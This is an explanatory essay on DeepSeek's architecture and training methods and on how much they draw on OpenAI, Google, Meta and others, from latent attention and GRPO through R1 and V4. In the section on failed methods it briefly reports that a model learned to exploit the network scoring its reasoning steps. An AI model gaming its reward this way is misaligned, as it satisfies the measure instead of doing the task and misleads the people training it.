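Without OpenAI, Chinese labs would have lost no weights and little of the architecture. OpenAI's main architectural contribution was to use only the decoder, the half of the original Transformer that writes text. Google researchers had trained a decoder on its own some months before the first GPT, to write Wikipedia-style articles, though OpenAI did far more to show what such a model could do at scale. OpenAI's token vocabulary was convenient for Alibaba, but Meta and 01.AI made their own with Google's free software.

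Training from human feedback would have been the largest loss. Bai and colleagues considered pretrained models usually unsuitable as assistants, and their annotators' preferences show how much this training helped. The training did much less for knowledge. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored 66.3% on MMLU before its training as an assistant and 66.5% afterwards, although its score on a programming test rose from 32.3% to 43.9%.

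01.AI trained its chat model to imitate fewer than 10,000 carefully checked conversations, an approach it took partly from Meta, and reported that people rated the result about as highly as GPT-3.5. This suggests that, once the aim was clear, a lab could reach the level of GPT-3.5 without OpenAI's reinforcement learning. But 01.AI had a year of ChatGPT to learn from by then, so its success does not show that a Chinese lab would have thought of building such an assistant.

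Anthropic contributed little to these models. It supplied a method for training reward models and a public preference dataset for testing them, both useful but replaceable. It released its best-known technical standard, the Model Context Protocol, only in November 2024. The protocol standardizes how models connect to outside tools and data, so it could help Chinese developers sell their models but not train them.

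## What did DeepSeek invent, and what did it adapt?

DeepSeek's first language model, from 2023, largely followed the design of Meta's Llama. Over the next three years the company redesigned most of the parts, usually to make its models cheaper to train or run. It nearly always started from a published idea, most often one of Google's, but a few of its changes went far enough to count as inventions.

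### Latent attention

A Transformer uses information from every earlier token to generate text. It computes a key and a value for each of those tokens and compares the keys with a query from the current position. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the model uses. Many units called heads do this in parallel. Servers cache the keys and values to avoid recomputing them, but with long texts the cache can fill a chip's memory.

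DeepSeek-V2 introduced multi-head latent attention in May 2024. It stores a compressed version of the keys and values. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the next model, V3, turns each token's internal vector h into a much shorter vector c, from which each head i gets its key and value:

c = D · h

keyᵢ = Kᵢ · c

valueᵢ = Vᵢ · c

D, Kᵢ and Vᵢ are matrices that the network learns. The vector h has 7,168 numbers and c has 512. The server stores c and another 64 numbers that record the token's position, which all the heads share. V3 has 128 heads, and each key and value would have 128 numbers, so the storage for one token in one layer is:

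ordinary attention: 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers

latent attention: 512 + 64 = 576 numbers

This makes the cache 57 times smaller. V3 has 61 layers, so at two bytes per number, the cache for a text of 128,000 tokens shrinks from about 512 gigabytes to about 9. The larger cache would not fit in the memory of six of DeepSeek's chips.

Storing the position separately also saves computation. To compare a query q with a key, the server needs the product of q and K · c. It can multiply q by K once and compare the result with every stored c, without expanding any of them. Applying rotary embeddings to K · c would have prevented this, because the rotation depends on each key's position.

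The saving is smaller in comparison with two designs that Google had already published, in which heads share keys and values:

| Design | Numbers stored per token and layer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, 128 heads | 32,768 |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 groups (Google, 2023) | 2,048 |
| Latent attention (DeepSeek, 2024) | 576 |
| Multi-query attention (Google, 2019) | 256 |

Many developers, including Meta, were using grouped-query attention by 2024. The version in the table needs 3.6 times as much memory as latent attention. Multi-query attention needs even less memory than latent attention, but it can make a model worse, whereas DeepSeek found that latent attention performed about as well as ordinary attention. Google had already identified the memory problem, and compressing data with smaller matrices is an old technique, but DeepSeek's way of applying that technique to the problem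 was new. It is probably DeepSeek's most original contribution to model design.

### Smaller experts and a simpler way to balance them

DeepSeek had already changed the mixture-of-experts design in January 2024. In earlier versions, such as Google's GShard, each layer had fairly few large experts, and each had to handle many unrelated kinds of token. DeepSeek divided the experts into smaller ones and used more of them for each token. If a layer uses two of its 16 experts for each token, there are 120 possible combinations. Splitting every expert into four and using eight of the 64 takes the same amount of computation but raises the number of combinations to about 4.4 billion.

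DeepSeek also used shared experts, which process every token so that the others don't all have to learn the same common knowledge. Microsoft had tried a shared expert in 2022, so DeepSeek's finer division of experts is more original. In most of its layers, V3 has one shared expert and 256 others, eight of which process each token. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

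A mixture-of-experts model can fail if its router keeps choosing the same few experts, which leaves the rest untrained and some chips idle. Google's solution was to add a penalty for imbalance, known as an auxiliary loss, to the error that training tries to reduce. But a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead gave each expert i a bias, bᵢ, and added it to the score sᵢ that measures how well the expert suits the token:

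choose the eight experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ

After each training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts by a small fixed amount and raises the bias of underused ones. The bias affects only which experts the router chooses. sᵢ alone still determines how much weight each chosen expert's output gets.

DeepSeek compared the two methods on a model with about 229 billion parameters. It used a model of the same size to test another change, multi-token prediction, in which the model also learns to predict the token after next.

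| Test | Balancing: penalty → bias | Prediction: one token → two |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 40.2 → 46.3 | 44.5 → 53.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.7 → 74.5 | 72.3 → 74.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 37.2 → 39.6 | 38.6 → 39.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.3 → 67.2 | 67.5 → 66.6 |

The gains from the bias may have little to do with removing the penalty. The original penalty applied to each passage separately, while the bias balances the experts over a whole batch of passages. When DeepSeek applied a penalty to whole batches in a smaller model, the error was 2.253, the same as with the bias, compared with 2.258 for the original penalty. The bias is a neat and apparently new method, but a conventional one could have produced much the same improvement. V3 keeps a very weak penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a passage.

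DeepSeek adapted multi-token prediction from Meta, whose researchers had published a version earlier in 2024. Meta's version predicted several future tokens independently, and DeepSeek changed it to predict them in order. The technique can also speed up text generation, because the model can guess a token ahead and then check the guess. DeepSeek later dropped multi-token prediction from pretraining and now trains a separate module afterwards to make the guesses, which suggests that the benefit to the main model was modest.

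### Eight-bit training

Developers usually trained large models with 16-bit numbers. In theory, 8-bit numbers double the speed of the main calculations, but an 8-bit number can take at most 256 values. Software therefore has to rescale the numbers to fit the available range, and a single extreme value can cause it to round the others very coarsely.

DeepSeek limited the loss of precision by separately scaling small groups of numbers, each containing either 128 of the values passing through the network or a 128-by-128 block of weights. Nvidia's H800 chips also lost precision because they added up the products of 8-bit numbers with only about 14 bits of precision. In a test that added 4,096 products at a time, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model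 in higher precision.

DeepSeek tested 8-bit training, with numbers scaled in small groups, on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens. Their prediction error stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training. Microsoft researchers had trained language models with 8-bit numbers in 2023, and Nvidia had already announced that its next chips would support scaling in small groups. DeepSeek's contribution was to make the method work in software on older chips and show that it worked for a very large model.

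### Computing while the data travel

V3's experts were spread over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens had to travel between servers. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to four servers and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle the traffic. Otherwise, communication would have taken about as long as computation.

DeepSeek also designed a scheduling method called DualPipe. It divided V3's layers among 16 groups of chips, which worked like stages on an assembly line. DualPipe feeds in batches of text from both ends of the line. It pairs a batch moving forward through the network with one moving back, when the chips calculate how to adjust the parameters. While one batch waits for data, the chips work on the other.

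Swiss researchers had published a two-way pipeline in 2021, and a team in Singapore had cut idle time in 2023 by splitting the backward pass in two. With 16 stages, a backward pass twice as long as the forward pass, and no communication time, DeepSeek's formulas give 45 units of idle time for the usual schedule, 15 for the Singapore schedule and 14 for DualPipe. Nearly all of DualPipe's advantage over the Singapore schedule must therefore come from overlapping communication with computation. DualPipe also needs two copies of the parameters, though spreading the experts over many chips keeps the extra memory manageable.

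### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek's reported cost for training V3 is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Later training, including reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The reported chip-hours are plausible. Training a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly ten times as much as GPT-3. Spread over the pretraining hours, that comes to about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, or 35% of an H800's top speed with 16-bit numbers. This rate is ordinary for a large training run, so undisclosed chips aren't needed to explain the pretraining figure. Pretraining would have taken about 54 days on the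 2,048 chips.

Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model, nearly 12 times as many as V3's pretraining. The Llama model uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses, and was trained on a similar amount of text. The two companies therefore got about the same amount of useful arithmetic from each chip-hour, and almost all of DeepSeek's saving in chip-hours came from using fewer parameters per token. Sparse models like V3 usually lose time to communication, but 8-bit arithmetic and DualPipe helped V3 run as efficiently as a dense model.

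In DeepSeek's own tests, the V3 base model beat Llama 3.1 by 87.1% to 84.4% on MMLU and by 61.6% to 49.0% on MATH. The models differed in training data as well as architecture, so architecture alone does not explain V3's lead.

The $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run. DeepSeek disclosed that it excludes earlier research and experiments with designs, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, and the cost table has no entry for training R1, though an internal version of R1 generated some of the worked answers used in V3's later training. The 10,000-chip cluster that High-Flyer built in 2021 cost a billion yuan, at least 25 times as much as the reported run. The $5.6 million is therefore a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the run with the method already known, but it greatly understates the cost of building a lab that could design V3.

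### Sparse attention and V4

Latent attention shrinks the cache, but the model still compares every new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. In September 2025 DeepSeek released an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, in which a small network that uses little compute, called an indexer, first selects which earlier tokens the model attends to. By December the indexer was part of the full V3.2, which DeepSeek (2025) described as built for agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves.

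*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the indexer's formula. Its score for an earlier position s, as seen from token t, is:

score(t, s) = Σ wₕ · max(0, qₕ · kₛ)

The indexer has its own small queries and keys. To score a position, each of its heads multiplies the query by that position's key, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies by a weight that depends on the current token. The sum across heads is the position's score, and the main attention step uses only the highest-scoring positions. The indexer still scores every position, but it does so with fewer and less precise numbers.

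OpenAI published a form of sparse attention in 2019 and used a version of it in GPT-3. OpenAI's developers fixed in advance which positions each token could use, whereas DeepSeek's indexer learns to choose them. According to DeepSeek (2026), the company cut its prices by more than half when it released V3.2-Exp. The price cut is better evidence of a real saving than the company's own estimates of computation, although a company can also cut prices to win customers.

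V4, which DeepSeek previewed in April 2026, compresses the text before searching it. Some layers merge the stored information for every four tokens into one entry and let the indexer choose among the entries. With a text of a million tokens, the larger version, V4-Pro, uses 1,024 of about 250,000 entries, or 0.4%. Other layers merge every 128 tokens and use all of the roughly 7,800 entries. Every layer also keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent words tend to matter most.

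DeepSeek estimates that at this length V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache, even though it uses more parameters for each token (49 billion, compared with 37 billion). The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% as much computation as V3.2 and 7% as much cache.

V4-Flash also seems to have taken little compute to train. It uses 13 billion parameters per token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which works out at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or three-quarters of V3's total. Before later training, it beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (68.3% against 65.5%). But it did worse on MATH (57.4% against 60.5%) and on one of the two programming tests. Better data probably account for some of the improvement.

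V4-Pro used about three times as much training compute as V3, and its training was less smooth, with repeated jumps in the model's error. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers and used two remedies. It developed the first itself: when a jump occurred, the software rewound training slightly and temporarily chose experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters. DeepSeek said it did not fully understand why this worked. The second remedy, capping the extreme values, came from OpenAI.

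V4 has several other borrowed parts. Its method for adjusting parameters, Muon, came from independent American researchers, and Moonshot had adapted it for larger models. V4 also lets an attention head ignore most of the text, a technique DeepSeek credited to OpenAI and an earlier academic paper. These parts are useful, though DeepSeek could probably have managed without them. They show that DeepSeek was still borrowing from OpenAI after it had become famous for its own methods.

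### Wider residual connections

In 2015, Microsoft's Beijing lab invented the residual network, in which each layer adds its result to a signal that otherwise passes through unchanged. In 2024, researchers at ByteDance proposed hyper-connections, which replace the single signal with several parallel ones and let the network learn how to mix them at every layer. Hyper-connections improved results at small scale but made large models unstable.

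Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, identified the cause as amplification that compounds across layers. If each layer's mixing strengthens the signal by 14%, 60 layers strengthen it by a factor of about 2,600. In a model with 27 billion parameters, they measured amplification by a factor of up to 3,000 and saw the error jump after about 12,000 training steps.

DeepSeek's solution was to restrict the table of numbers that controls the mixing so that no number is negative and every row and column adds up to 1. Each new signal is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing cannot amplify the signals. This remains true across many layers, because multiplying two such tables gives another of the same kind. The software uses a method from 1967 to get the numbers into this form, rescaling the rows and columns in turn. With four parallel signals, training took 6.7% longer.

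DeepSeek used the method in V4, so it has worked in a very large model. *KromHC* (2026), which proposes an alternative, points out that the rescaling does not guarantee exact sums and needs custom software to run fast. Most of this work took place in China, where one company proposed the idea and another made it work at scale.

### V4.1-Flash and a lookup memory

DeepSeek based the layer structure of its newest model, V4.1-Flash (September 2026), on YOCO, a design that Microsoft researchers had published in 2024. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose 40 layers are split into two halves. When the model reads a long prompt, almost all of the text passes through only the first half, and the second half builds its long-range keys and values from the first half's output. The model therefore uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes.

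Layers also share their caches, and most of the stored numbers take up only four bits. The main cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash's takes. DeepSeek's first model needed roughly 390 kilobytes per token, 437 times as much as the 890-byte cache.

V4.1-Flash also contains Engram, a set of lookup tables with 196 billion parameters. A fixed formula matches each sequence of two, three or four tokens to places in the tables, and the model can add the numbers stored there to its calculations. This lets it look up a familiar phrase without using several layers to work out its meaning. Because the places depend only on the text, the server can fetch the numbers early from ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than memory on the AI chip. Language models made from tables of short word sequences predate neural ones, so DeepSeek's contribution was to add such tables to a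 modern network.

These savings reached customers. Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that DeepSeek's off-peak price was $0.15 per million tokens of new input but only $0.003 per million for input already in the cache. The difference matters for agents, which reread the same files many times. Early outside tests suggested that the model was good value but not clearly ahead in ability. DeepSeek said an October update made the model faster and its answers shorter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026).

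DeepSeek wrote that V4.1-Flash's later training "introduces no algorithmic innovation" and that all the substantive changes at that stage were in the data.

### Whose ideas, and who uses them now

Most of DeepSeek's architecture work improved on designs from Google, Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance. Little of it drew on OpenAI's research, and almost none on Anthropic's. Without those two companies, DeepSeek would still have had nearly all of the papers it built on, though it might have had less reason to build such large models.

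DeepSeek's latent attention, bias method and learned indexer all solved known problems in ways that do not seem to have been used before. Its 8-bit training and DualPipe are better described as excellent engineering. These results have forerunners, but so do Google's mixture-of-experts models and Meta's multi-token prediction. It would be unfair to call DeepSeek's work imitation for that reason, since by that standard hardly anyone in the field has invented anything.

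Developers abroad have adopted some of these techniques. The French company Mistral closely based Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on V3's architecture, including latent attention. The American start-up Arcee used DeepSeek's small and shared experts in its Trinity models, along with a version of the bias method. Both companies publish their models' weights, so outsiders can check the designs.

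Other signs of influence are weaker. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), from the American chipmaker AMD, cites DeepSeek's V2, V3 and V4 reports, but a citation is not evidence that AMD used the techniques. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) mention Nvidia's Nemotron as an example of models trained on DeepSeek's outputs, which doesn't require adopting DeepSeek's techniques. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether they have adopted anything from DeepSeek.

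### Did the chip shortage cause the inventions?

A popular explanation is that American export controls forced DeepSeek to be inventive, and Liang's remarks about limited resources partly support this. Nvidia's H800, made for China, has slower links between the chips in a server than the H100, and DeepSeek avoided a common way of splitting models across chips that relies heavily on those links.

But most of the hardware problems that V3's engineers described were not specific to China. The slowest links they had to work around ran between servers, at about 50 gigabytes per second, and American labs used similar equipment. DeepSeek attributed the 14-bit additions to the whole generation of Nvidia chips, which includes the H100. Companies with plenty of chips also want cheaper models. Google, which has more computing power than almost anyone, invented mixture-of-experts language models and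 both attention designs that latent attention competes with.

Other Chinese labs faced the same controls but responded differently. Alibaba, for example, was still using a Llama-based design in early 2025. DeepSeek also had a better supply of chips than most of these labs because High-Flyer had bought them early. Hyper-connections are also hard to explain as a response to slow links between chips, since they increase the data that chips have to exchange.

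The chip shortage may have eased since V3. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported finding "fingerprints" of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in the published weights of six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, according to cnyes (2026), a Taiwanese financial news site. If he is right, scarcity is a weaker explanation for DeepSeek's latest work, though his finding has little bearing on the techniques the company introduced in 2024.

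The chip shortage probably influenced what DeepSeek chose to work on. V4's designers wanted the model to run well with slower connections, and they tested part of their software on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's. In December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 on Ascend. A lab that could count on buying Nvidia's best chips would have had less reason to do that work. But the shortage does not explain why DeepSeek produced more of these techniques than its Chinese rivals. Liang's money, his early chip purchases and his insistence on original research seem to explain this better.

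## Was DeepSeek's R1 a copy of OpenAI's o1 or a parallel discovery?

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as the finished o1 on mathematics. DeepSeek had published its training algorithm before o1-preview came out, and it seems to have worked out most of the remaining method on its own. But three Chinese labs released reasoning models within about four months of o1-preview, so OpenAI's example probably persuaded them that the idea deserved much more effort.

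| Date | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeek | DeepSeekMath, a small model trained with a new algorithm, GRPO |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview |
| November 2024 | Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | The full o1 |
| January 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 and R1-Zero |

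OpenAI's o1 is a better test than GPT-3 of what Chinese labs needed from the company. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-3 and published most of the method at the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. With o1, it demonstrated the model but published very little of the method.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), was mostly about results. The model ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions. Its score on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, would have put it among the top 500 students in the country. It also beat people with PhDs on a test of physics, biology and chemistry.

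OpenAI described o1's training in a few sentences. It said that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to make good use of its chain of thought, the steps it writes out before answering, and that performance kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think. The system card that OpenAI (2024) issued in December repeated that o1 was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought.

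OpenAI did not disclose o1's algorithm, the way it scored answers, the training data, the size of the model or the compute. It also hid the chain of thought from users. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* criticised this for making the models less transparent than earlier ones. Hiding the chain of thought made o1 harder to copy, since a rival could collect the answers but not the reasoning behind them.

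Rivals therefore learned that the approach worked and roughly what to try. The starting point was already public. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison described o1 as an extension of the familiar "think step by step" prompting trick, which dates from a May 2022 paper.

### How GRPO works

DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning algorithm seven months before o1-preview. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of the group:

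Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Aᵢ is called the advantage. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433:

right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73

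each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

If three of the four answers were right, each right answer would get an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success on a hard question therefore counts for more than a routine success on an easy one. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a later variant, DAPO, that leaves out such groups of answers.

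The algorithm also limits how far each update can move the model. It adjusts the parameters to maximise:

average over the group of min(ρᵢ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · KL

Here ρᵢ is the probability of the answer under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, for example, raising a good answer's probability by more than 20% in one update brings no further gain. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

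The clipping comes from PPO, which OpenAI published in 2017. GRPO and PPO differ mainly in how they determine whether an answer was better than expected. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from each point in the answer. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation. The final reward is also especially hard to predict during a long chain of thought, because the model may correct an early mistake later.

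GRPO made this kind of training cheaper but probably was not essential to it. DeepSeek later compared GRPO with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI had published, on a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did much worse with the usual value of one setting, but nearly matched GRPO once the researchers tuned that setting. A lab that knew only PPO could therefore have got similar results at a higher cost.

### What DeepSeek could do in February 2024

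DeepSeekMath has 7 billion parameters. GRPO raised its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%, close to GPT-4's 52.9%. This was impressive for such a small model, but its training still differed considerably from R1's. DeepSeek limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room for a model to check its work or start again. It also scored answers with a trained reward model rather than an automatic check.

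DeepSeek therefore had the algorithm well before o1. *DeepSeekMath* reports that the algorithm improved a mathematics model by about five points, but nothing in the paper suggests that DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to produce very long chains of thought.

### The R1-Zero experiment

DeepSeek released two models in January 2025, R1-Zero as the purer experiment and R1 as the product. The details below come from the latest version of the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which also appeared in *Nature* in September 2025.

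DeepSeek started with the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. Developers normally begin by training a model to imitate worked examples. DeepSeek skipped this step because it suspected that human examples would limit the kinds of reasoning the model tried. Its only instruction to the model was to write its reasoning and then its answer, each inside its own pair of tags.

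The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to proper use of the tags. Software checked answers by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running a program on test cases. The reward did not directly measure the quality of the reasoning or the length of the answer.

At every training step, the model answered each of 32 questions 16 times. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, producing about 5.3 million answers, in a little over eight days on 512 H800 chips.

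On the 2024 AIME, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts. As training went on, the model wrote longer answers and began to check its work and try other approaches. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common.

DeepSeek emphasized an "aha moment" late in training, when the model began to use "wait" far more often. The increase came after about step 8,000, and at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. DeepSeek credits the longer limit with a jump in answer length and performance at that point, so the limit may also explain some of the increased use of "wait".

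Reinforcement learning strengthened abilities that the base model already showed occasionally. The base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked solutions. When DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, their answers tended to become repetitive as they got longer, and their AIME scores barely improved.

### From R1-Zero to R1

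R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It then started again from the base model and trained it on about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of which involved reasoning. A final round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and safety.

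These stages improved R1's mathematics only slightly but made it a much better assistant. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, 1.9 points more than R1-Zero. On ArenaHard, a test of chatbot answers, it scored 92.3, compared with 53.6 for R1-Zero. This part of the work followed the general approach OpenAI had used for its chatbots.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 80% | 75% |
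| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SimpleQA (little-known facts) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek took most of o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. The 2025 AIME is a better test of the two models because it took place after R1's release, so its questions could not have been in the training data. R1 did slightly worse than o1 on it, but far better than any model that had not learned to reason in this way. R1's weakness on little-known facts probably comes more from its base model than from its reasoning.

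### Evidence that DeepSeek found the method itself

DeepSeek could not have followed o1's recipe from published work, because OpenAI had not published it. The base model's pretraining data also ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview. That data did include web pages with answers from earlier OpenAI models, and how much DeepSeek gained from OpenAI's outputs is a separate question.

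DeepSeek also described two methods that failed. It tried rewarding each step of the model's reasoning, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had explored, but the steps were hard to define and to judge, and the model learned to exploit the network that scored them. It also tried searching through many possible continuations with a tree search modelled on AlphaGo. Text offers far more possible next moves than a board game does, and DeepSeek could not train a network to evaluate them well enough. A lab that knew how OpenAI had trained o1 would probably have spent less time on these methods, unless OpenAI had used them itself.

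*Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method from Moonshot, which also compares each answer with the average of its group and does not use a second network to predict rewards. The model scored 77.5% on the AIME. Moonshot could have taken some of this from *DeepSeekMath*, but its algorithm is not the same as GRPO, and it published its report in the same week as DeepSeek's. That two labs succeeded so close together suggests the method was not very hard to find once a lab was looking for it.

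QwQ-32B-Preview is less informative about methods, because Alibaba released its weights without a detailed account of its training. DeepSeek measured QwQ's AIME score at 50.0%. When DeepSeek applied its own reinforcement learning to an Alibaba base model of the same size, the model scored 47.0%, so reaching QwQ's score did not require an unusually powerful method.

In January 2025 Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, wrote on X that DeepSeek's paper showed the company had independently found some of the core ideas that OpenAI had found on its way to o1. Chen knew how OpenAI had trained o1, so he could compare the two models' training in a way outsiders cannot. He had little reason to flatter a competitor, although his wording also reminded readers that OpenAI had got there first. OpenAI has not published how it trained o1, so nobody outside the company can tell how many ideas he meant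 by "some".

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took a similar view. According to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*, he thought DeepSeek had added its own ideas to others' published research. LeCun was arguing for open research, but his description fits GRPO well, because GRPO is a simpler version of an OpenAI algorithm.

### The four-minute mile

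Roger Bannister ran the first sub-four-minute mile in May 1954, and John Landy beat his time less than seven weeks later. Landy had been close for more than a year, so Bannister can't have given him the ability. People often tell the story to argue that just knowing something is possible can help others do it.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, applies the idea to AI. Once one lab makes a breakthrough, others realise they could do it too and put their effort into reproducing it. Its examples include reasoning models and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team got fairly close to AlphaFold 2 within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. On one measure of accuracy, the team's program scored about 80%, compared with 90% for DeepMind's.

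The timing of the Chinese models fits this pattern. No Chinese lab released a reasoning model in the seven months between DeepSeekMath and o1-preview, but three did in the four months after o1-preview. Moonshot cites OpenAI in its report for the idea of training chains of thought by reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek calls o1 "the first reasoning model" in its paper.

The release of R1 soon after o1-preview could be a coincidence. DeepSeek found that the method needed a large base model, and V3 was ready only at the end of 2024, so R1 might have appeared in January 2025 whatever OpenAI did. But DeepSeek also lists its previous model, V2, among those large enough for the method to work, and V2 came out in May 2024, four months before o1-preview. DeepSeek could have run the experiment then, so by the time o1-preview appeared, either it had not tried seriously or it had not yet found the right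 approach.

DeepSeek applied its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model from August 2024, and reached 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own assistant version. If this experiment took place before o1's launch, it would be strong evidence of a parallel discovery. DeepSeek's paper can be read that way, but it may mean only that Alibaba had released the model by then. The second reading better fits the experiment's stated purpose, which was to use a base model that could not have seen any text from reasoning models.

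DeepSeek had a head start, since R1-Lite-Preview came out only about ten weeks after o1-preview. But that may not be as fast as it looks. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. It also points out that OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before the announcement, which would put DeepSeek further behind than the release dates suggest.

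### What it cost to try

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and o1 about 4 × 10^25, ten times as much. It calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate". That figure assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later training added relatively little. The difference is therefore mostly a guess about the two base models and is very weak evidence that DeepSeek had a more efficient way to teach reasoning.

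DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours and the remaining work on R1 took 46,000. Together, that was about 5% of the chip-hours used for V3, and it cost $294,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. These figures leave out earlier experiments and failed attempts, but they suggest that reasoning was cheap to add once a lab had a strong base model.

This makes it unlikely that a lack of money or chips held DeepSeek back before o1. It had a suitable algorithm from February 2024 and a large enough model from May. It seems to have lacked a good reason to believe that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought would do much more than add a few points to a mathematics score. OpenAI gave it that reason and a strong hint about which approach to try.

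DeepSeek was therefore a fast follower in deciding to attempt R1, but it developed the method largely independently. Without o1, it would probably still have built a reasoning model, perhaps some months to a year later. Its researchers were already using reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning, and they would have had V3 to experiment on by the end of 2024. The delay could have been much longer, because the method at first failed on small models, and researchers can easily give up after such a failure.

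Researchers elsewhere then learned the method mainly from DeepSeek, because it had published the details. *Reasoning Curriculum* attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still built on the algorithm more than two years after DeepSeek introduced it.

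## How much comes from training on American models' outputs?

A lab can develop its own training methods and still train its model on another model's answers. Several Chinese labs have very probably done this with American models, mostly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. This practice, called distillation, seems to have saved them time and compute on particular skills such as programming. But it can't replace pretraining or a lab's own reinforcement learning, so it is unlikely to be the main reason they came close to the frontier.

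### How a student learns from a teacher

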